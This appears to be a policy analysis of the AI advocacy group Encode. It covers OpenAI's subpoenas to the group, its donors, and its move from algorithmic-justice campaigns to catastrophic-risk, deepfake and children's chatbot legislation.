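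Kwon published the list of demands, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced it. There were nine:

- **Musk's role:** whether he or his associates had helped to form Encode, given it money, or coordinated its work on OpenAI.
- **Other outsiders:** Encode's communications about OpenAI with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute.
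- **All funders:** the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates.
- **OpenAI's structure:** all documents about how the company was governed or might change, about an open letter to it with any link to Musk, and about bids to buy it.
- **SB 53:** all documents and communications about the bill or its possible effect on OpenAI.

Six of the nine requests name Musk. OpenAI had some legal basis for those, because it was suing him for harassment and wanted to know whether he had organised its critics. It also had reason to be curious about the Future of Life Institute, since Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, although Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency donation in 2021 was far larger. The demands to identify every donor and hand over every document about SB 53 are much harder to justify. Neither was limited to Musk, and the second would have given OpenAI its opponents'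 private discussions of a bill that would regulate the company.

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode, because Encode had been among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk and its funding was not "fully disclosed". He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers usually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But Goldman reported that the company had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

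Kwon was right that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding. But the Future of Life Institute had published its $250,000 grant to Encode six months before the subpoenas, so OpenAI could have learned of at least one large donor without going to court.

His explanation also doesn't fit the other recipients well. Michael Page, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, knew of three other nonprofits that had received subpoenas: the Midas Project, Eko and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). None had filed a brief in the Musk case, and all three had publicly criticised Musk and joined campaigns criticising the restructuring. Kwon answered that the Midas Project had also backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but by that standard almost any critic of the plan could have expected a subpoena.

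Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. The technology journalist Timothy Lee suggested instead that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. Lee's explanation is less convincing because Kwon defended the requests when he could have blamed the lawyers. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a copy of a Verge report, the court said in August that it was reconsidering its permission for part of OpenAI's evidence-gathering after seeing how far the company was taking it.

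Encode answered that Musk had never funded it or spoken to it. It objected to the demands and handed over no documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. The two accounts are compatible, and they mean OpenAI never saw a list of Encode's donors. No evidence has emerged that Musk was one of them, but the main evidence that he wasn't is Encode's own denial.

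Several of the groups shared a wealthy donor, Tallinn, though he was not the one OpenAI had named. In SFF's 2024 round, he gave money to Encode Justice, the Midas Project ($31,000) and LASST ($278,000). As an investor in Anthropic, he arguably had what Kwon called a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". But the shared funding is better evidence of a shared concern about AI than of a conspiracy, because SFF published the grants itself, they were for general support, and nothing suggests that Tallinn directed the brief or the campaigns.

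### Was Encode appeasing OpenAI?

Calvin waited to tell his story until October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great". Encode then put out a much softer statement. In her interview for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi quoted Encode as saying that it was "reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion", that the company wanted to be "a force for good", that its success was "critical to American dominance", and that people criticised it "disproportionately". She thought Encode had been intimidated and was trying to appease the company.

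Revanur replied that the statement had also said OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standards it should hold itself to. She had wanted to publicise the incident without making future cooperation impossible, because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill. She felt vindicated when OpenAI later supported the Illinois law, which includes outside audits. She credited Encode only in part, and also cited pressure from OpenAI's employees and a realisation in the company that fighting all regulation wasn't working.

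Encode was already using some of this language months before any subpoena, when its December 2024 press release described its aim as policies that "maintain American dominance" in AI. Revanur had also told reporters "we respect OpenAI and want its mission to succeed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Encode kept supporting SB 53 and didn't hand over its documents, so the subpoenas don't seem to have changed what it did.

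The line about collusion is harder to defend. If OpenAI's concerns were reasonable, its subpoenas were at worst too broad, a much milder charge than Calvin's claim that they were a pretext. Encode was under pressure here even though OpenAI gave it no money, because a group that lobbies from the inside needs companies to keep talking to it and so has a reason to soften its criticism. Revanur more or less accepts this trade-off in her defence. It may well be worth making, but a campaign group that never expected to negotiate with OpenAI could have spoken more freely.

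### The charge that wealthy donors are behind it

Those who say that hidden money drives groups like Encode usually have interests of their own. OpenAI wanted to defend its restructuring and influence a bill. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and AI companies, has warned of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". InfluenceWatch, which has a conservative publisher, emphasises that the Omidyar Network leans left, but this doesn't explain why Encode later moved towards frontier AI and began working with Republicans.

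Revanur called suggestions that Encode had other motives "false and a distraction". The difference in funding also supports her case. According to Qureshi, Leading the Future had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterm elections, about 150 times the $816,000 in published grants to Encode from AI safety funders. In a report that the U.S. Senate (2025) posted that July, Encode listed $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses, which exclude its work in Sacramento.

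But Encode is a small part of a wealthier network. SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, most of it to groups working on AI. Tallinn, who backs Encode, has also funded some of its sympathetic listeners. In 2024 he gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, whose interviewer still questioned Revanur sharply. That year he also made an unconditional gift of $200,000 to Mowshowitz, one of the loudest critics of the subpoenas.

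Encode had existed for more than three years, and had already changed its agenda, before its first published grant from an AI safety funder, so "vehicle" is the wrong word for it. It is fairer to say that Encode now depends on donors who share its views, at least for the part of its income that is public. They don't need to tell it what to think, but it could lose their money if it changed its views again.

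## What became of its algorithmic-justice agenda?

By August 2026, Encode no longer advertised any campaigns against biased algorithms, though it could have spent its general grants on them. It still works on some present harms, mainly sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children. These are different from the harms the students set out to fight in 2020, and most of Encode's allies have changed too.

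### Priorities in 2021, 2024 and 2026

The table compares the group's public priorities in 2021, 2024 and 2026. The 2021 column draws on the group's website at the time and on Mic's profile. The 2024 column comes mostly from AI 2030, by Revanur and colleagues, and from the chapters' work. The 2026 column draws on Encode's home page and statement of values.

| Subject | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
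|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and other court algorithms | Founding campaign | General call for audits and redress | Absent | Dropped |
| Police facial recognition | Federal ban on government use | Example of discrimination, no call for a ban | Absent | Dropped |
| Surveillance in schools | Ban in Massachusetts schools | Chapters seek a national ban | Absent | Dropped |
| Health care | Listed subject, lesson plans | Four advisers, no separate goal on bias | Absent | Dropped |
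| Immigration | Listed subject | One chapter plans a campaign | Absent | Dropped |
| Teaching students about AI | Workshops | Workshops, call for public funding | Absent | Dropped |
| Sexual deepfakes | Absent | Limits on their spread, federal bills | TAKE IT DOWN Act among its wins | New, continued |
| AI companions | Absent | Labels and a right to opt out | Part of the children's safety priority | New, expanded |
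| Concentrated power | Fear of government surveillance | Surveillance and market power | One of three priorities | Changed |
| Catastrophic risk | Absent | Three of 22 goals | One of three priorities, main work | New, now central |

Encode may still do some work on the dropped subjects without publicising it. Even in 2024, it gave some of them little attention. AI 2030 mentioned people "standing trial" or "seeking healthcare" and called for audits that would have covered bail scores, but it did not name those scores. The group's council had no adviser on immigration, and the only known mention of the subject that year was in the North Carolina chapter's plans.

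Facial recognition faded from Encode's agenda more slowly. In 2024, Encode Justice still claimed on its home page to have contributed to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. Encode still listed testimony in favor of such limits in 2025, but the testimony was undated and may have been years old.

Of Encode's current concerns, concentrated power is the closest to its early agenda. In 2021 the students feared that officials would use accurate surveillance against voters and protesters. Encode now argues that AI should expand liberty for everyone, "not power and wealth for a few". But Revanur also wants courts and legislatures to adopt AI faster, which would have surprised the volunteers of 2020. She told 80,000 Hours that the executive branch will probably grasp how powerful AI is before the other branches do, and she sees faster adoption as a way to keep the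 balance between them.

In an early 2024 interview, Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*, Revanur warned that people tend to defer to algorithms because they seem objective, which can make human oversight "somewhat illusory". Using AI to research a case is different from jailing a person because of a score, but this problem applies to both. She did not explain in 2026 how courts would avoid it.

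### The school campaign of September 2024

The last known campaign against facial recognition under Encode's name took place on 27 and 28 September 2024. Chapters joined Fight for the Future in actions in California, Georgia, New York and Washington, according to Fight for the Future's *Students Across the Country Call for a Back-to-School Ban on Facial Recognition* (2024).

The California chapter held an online "learn-athon" with speakers from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, and participants emailed the state board of education. Georgia's chapter organised a similar event. In Prospect Park in New York City, students and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project collected signatures and wrote to federal officials and state lawmakers. Adult organisations, including EPIC, hand-delivered nearly 12,000 signatures to the Department of Education in Washington.

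The campaigners wanted the department to advise schools against the technology and state agencies to prohibit it, as New York's education department had done. They repeated the 2021 arguments about error and surveillance, and added that the software lets anyone with access track who talks to whom or how often someone goes to the bathroom.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the next day. The national leaders had spent the year on a bill about mass casualties while high-school students in the same organisation were campaigning about school cameras. The two efforts seem to have been largely separate. Jia M., a high-school student who led the New York chapter, was the press contact for the school actions, and the announcement quoted none of the national leaders.

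But those leaders were still interested in the subject. Earlier that year, Revanur said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that facial recognition could make schools less safe. She gave the example of Sandy Hook Elementary School, the site of a mass shooting, where she said hackers had accessed the feeds from cameras installed to protect the children.

The federal part of the campaign relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it less than four months into the campaign. This removed the campaigners' legal argument but not their reasons for wanting a ban. The decline of the chapters probably mattered more, because they were the part of Encode that did this work, and none of the professionals who replaced them appears to have taken it over.

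### Deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Encode continued its work on deepfakes after professionals took over from students. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can treat failure to comply as an unfair business practice.

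Gandhi and Billen (2025), in *The US Senate's Passage of the TAKE IT DOWN ACT is Progress*, explained why Encode preferred this approach over regulating the software. Anyone can copy and modify the open models that produce the fakes, and many of the websites offering them are overseas, while American platforms are easier to reach. They also pointed to a gap in the law on child sexual abuse images, which did not cover nude fakes of children unless they were "sexually explicit". Such fakes were already common in schools, where surveys found that nearly one in five high-school students knew of a victim among their peers.

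Encode organised coalition letters, published opinion pieces and brought victims and students together with the TAKE IT DOWN Act's Senate sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It also ran a petition with Americans for Responsible Innovation, announced in Encode's *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024). The two groups asked the House to pass the bill by the end of 2024, along with the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The petition drew over 7,500 responses, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes TAKE IT DOWN Act*, but Congress cut the TAKE IT DOWN Act from its year-end spending deal.

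When the bill returned in 2025, it passed both chambers almost unanimously. More than 100 organisations had endorsed it, including Microsoft and Meta. With so much support, it would very likely have passed without Encode, although its letters and meetings may have helped keep the bill on the agenda.

The main opponents were digital-rights groups, including EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Fight for the Future. They wrote to the Senate that the removal rule covers a much wider range of images than the criminal provision does. They also objected that the rule has no safeguard against false complaints. A small website with 48 hours to act may delete satire or journalism rather than investigate, and a service with encrypted messages cannot see what it is supposed to remove.

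Some victims' advocates shared these concerns. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against intimate images published without consent, called the removal rule "highly susceptible to misuse", according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* (Williams, 2025) described a fear that conservatives could use such laws against sex education or information about LGBTQ+ people.

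Gandhi and Billen replied that senators had amended the bill to require proof that the person shown did not consent, and had lowered the penalties for publishing fakes. They added that nobody could be punished without causing harm or intending to. These points answer concerns about the crime well, but they don't address false complaints under the removal rule. On encryption, they pointed out that companies with encrypted services, including Snap and Google, supported the bill. That suggests the companies expected to be able to comply, but it doesn't protect lawful posts from removal.

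Encode's support for the bill put it at odds with former partners. Fight for the Future signed the critical letter less than five months after the school actions, and three Encode Justice chapters had belonged to EFF's network of local groups.

It is also hard to reconcile with the limits Revanur had set out for such laws. She told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that rules on deepfakes need clear exceptions for political satire and other protected speech, and AI 2030 called for them to be "narrowly scoped". The criminal part of the Act comes much closer to this standard than the removal rule does. Encode now checks allies' child-safety bills for threats to free speech, but Revanur gave 80,000 Hours no example of a bill that Encode had refused to support for that reason.

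### Children, chatbots and cloned voices

Encode's requests on AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, have become more specific. After the death of Sewell Setzer III in 2024, it asked in general terms for more transparency, attention to users' safety and investment in prevention. The following year it supported California's AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Rogers (2026) described AB 1064, the stricter of the state's two bills on AI companions, as in effect a ban on AI friends for children until they were proven completely safe. Governor Newsom chose the other bill, SB 243, which permits the products but requires safeguards.

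In 2026 Encode endorsed the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill by Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz. It would require parental consent before a child could open an account, require protections to be on by default, and ban advertising targeted at children. Gandhi called it "a smart, bipartisan step forward" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026).

The other supporters on that list include the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the American Principles Project and Concerned Women for America, which complained that chatbots expose children to "false gender ideology". The ACLU, EFF and Fight for the Future are not on it. Cruz, who chairs the committee that published the list, had reason to display conservative supporters, so it may not represent everyone who backed the bill. Still, it shows how much Encode's allies have changed since its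 students campaigned with the ACLU of Massachusetts and a group of young immigrants.

Laws like these raise a different free-speech problem. To protect children, a company has to know which users are children, which usually means checking everyone's age. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, accepts that chatbots need rules to protect children, but criticises many of the nearly 100 state bills for burdening adults by relying on age checks and vague definitions of harm. AI 2030 had called online anonymity "a core right" and opposed making people prove that they are human. Age checks are a different demand, but they can expose a user's identity just as easily.

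Voice cloning is mostly a concern of the singers and actors in Encode's coalition. In May 2026 members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voices and likenesses (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Encode does not appear to have endorsed it. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group that supports the DEFIANCE Act, called NO FAKES "dangerous" because its removal system would be even broader and could help large media companies exploit people's likenesses.

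### The old agenda or a new coalition?

Like the newer causes, the students' work in 2021 dealt with technology that affected people their own age. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they were taking on exam-monitoring software and systems that try to predict which students will become violent. Their education director gave talks on how social media keeps users hooked, a complaint now common in debates about chatbots. In June 2024 Billen told Quach that deepfakes and disinformation were the dangers young people felt most directly.

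But the politics is different, because in 2021 the group mostly wanted to restrict what police, courts and schools could do with software, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a federal crime. According to Williams, police associations were among the 102 supporters listed by Cruz's office. Someone can consistently want both to limit police surveillance and to prosecute people who publish sexual fakes, but work on the second doesn't help defendants with unfair risk scores.

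By early 2024, Revanur had joined a campaign, led by the Future of Life Institute and Control AI, to make everyone from developers to users liable for harmful deepfakes. She described the subject as common ground between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe. She joined more than a year before the House passed the moratorium, so Encode did not take up deepfakes just to recruit conservatives against federal preemption.

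Child safety later became useful to the coalition. In June 2025 Encode and three partners led more than 140 children's safety organisations in opposing the moratorium, according to Encode Justice's old website. Those groups may become harder to keep involved, because the Trump administration has asked Congress to leave state laws on children and chatbots alone, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). If Congress did so while overriding the frontier laws, many child-safety groups would have less reason to fight. Encode therefore has a strategic reason, as well as a sincere one, to support those groups' bills.

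Its leaders' growing interest in frontier models and the loss of its chapters better explain why Encode dropped facial recognition than a need for Republican allies does. Revanur had told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that conservatives feared the technology's use for political profiling while the left feared discrimination, so both could support limits. In 2026 she said that Encode looks for political candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously and have ambitious plans on "near-term issues like job loss and kid safety", but she did not mention discrimination or surveillance.

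### Can one group work on both?

Encode Justice made its fullest case for addressing present and future risks together on 25 October 2023, in a letter to eight members of Congress written with the Future of Life Institute. The letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), rejected "the false choice" between documented harms and possible catastrophes. It proposed requiring developers to hold a federal licence for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that the system was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

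Revanur argued on the institute's podcast that one set of rules can serve both purposes. She said mandatory impact assessments could uncover both bias and larger dangers. The podcast described the divide as "illusory", and she thought it more useful to distinguish between people who wanted regulation and people who did not.

The quarrel she wanted to end had become bitter in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned with existing harms and those concerned with future ones. Critics in AI ethics, the field that studies bias and other effects on society, made two complaints.

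The first was about attention. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", as quoted in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*. Paul reports in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that the philosopher Émile Torres complained that the pause letter contained nothing about social justice or the harm AI companies had already done.

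The second complaint, made in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, was that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate power in technology companies. The statement's signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League, which had worked with Encode Justice in 2021, and Alondra Nelson, who had praised Encode Justice's students.

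These critics objected to the pause letter and the choice of experts in official discussions, and none of them named Encode. Other AI ethics researchers may have criticised Encode by name, but no prominent example has emerged. Encode's chapters faded without an announcement, so there was no obvious occasion for a public break.

Encode's record largely supports the complaint about attention. The licensing proposal would have covered both kinds of harm, but the safety duties in the state laws Encode later helped pass concern only catastrophic risk. Encode's *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 reply to the bill's opponents, presents this limit as an advantage, stressing that developers would report only on "a very narrowly defined set of highly severe risks". The narrow scope probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also means that these laws do not cover bail scores, however biased. Of the eight wins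 listed on Encode's home page, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly addresses harm that AI already does to individuals.

Encode kept working on deepfakes and children's safety even as it turned to catastrophic risk. The two agendas conflicted little while volunteers could pursue one and staff the other, as they did in September 2024. Choosing between them became harder once about ten employees had to do everything. Algorithmic-justice campaigns also may not have suffered much from Encode's shift, because older organisations such as the ACLU had led most of them and could continue without Encode.

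Some of Encode's work still indirectly protects its old agenda. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws on discrimination as well as those on frontier models, so its defeat helped supporters of both. When Encode welcomed a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, it repeated their concern for patients in the health care system. Billen's comment mentioned deepfakes and scams.

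The complaint about power applies less well to Encode, which refuses corporate donations, opposed OpenAI's restructuring and backed bills that large companies fought. But Revanur told 80,000 Hours that one "incredibly effective" method is to find something a couple of AI companies already do voluntarily and make it compulsory for the industry. This can bind companies that would otherwise do less, though it also gives the leading companies a lot of influence over what the law requires.

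Encode's choice of advisers raises a similar concern. Encode lists academics, AI safety researchers, employees of AI companies and its own sceptics among the people it consults. It doesn't mention people whom an algorithm has misidentified or kept in jail, although Revanur complained in 2021 that experts shut such people out of the debate.
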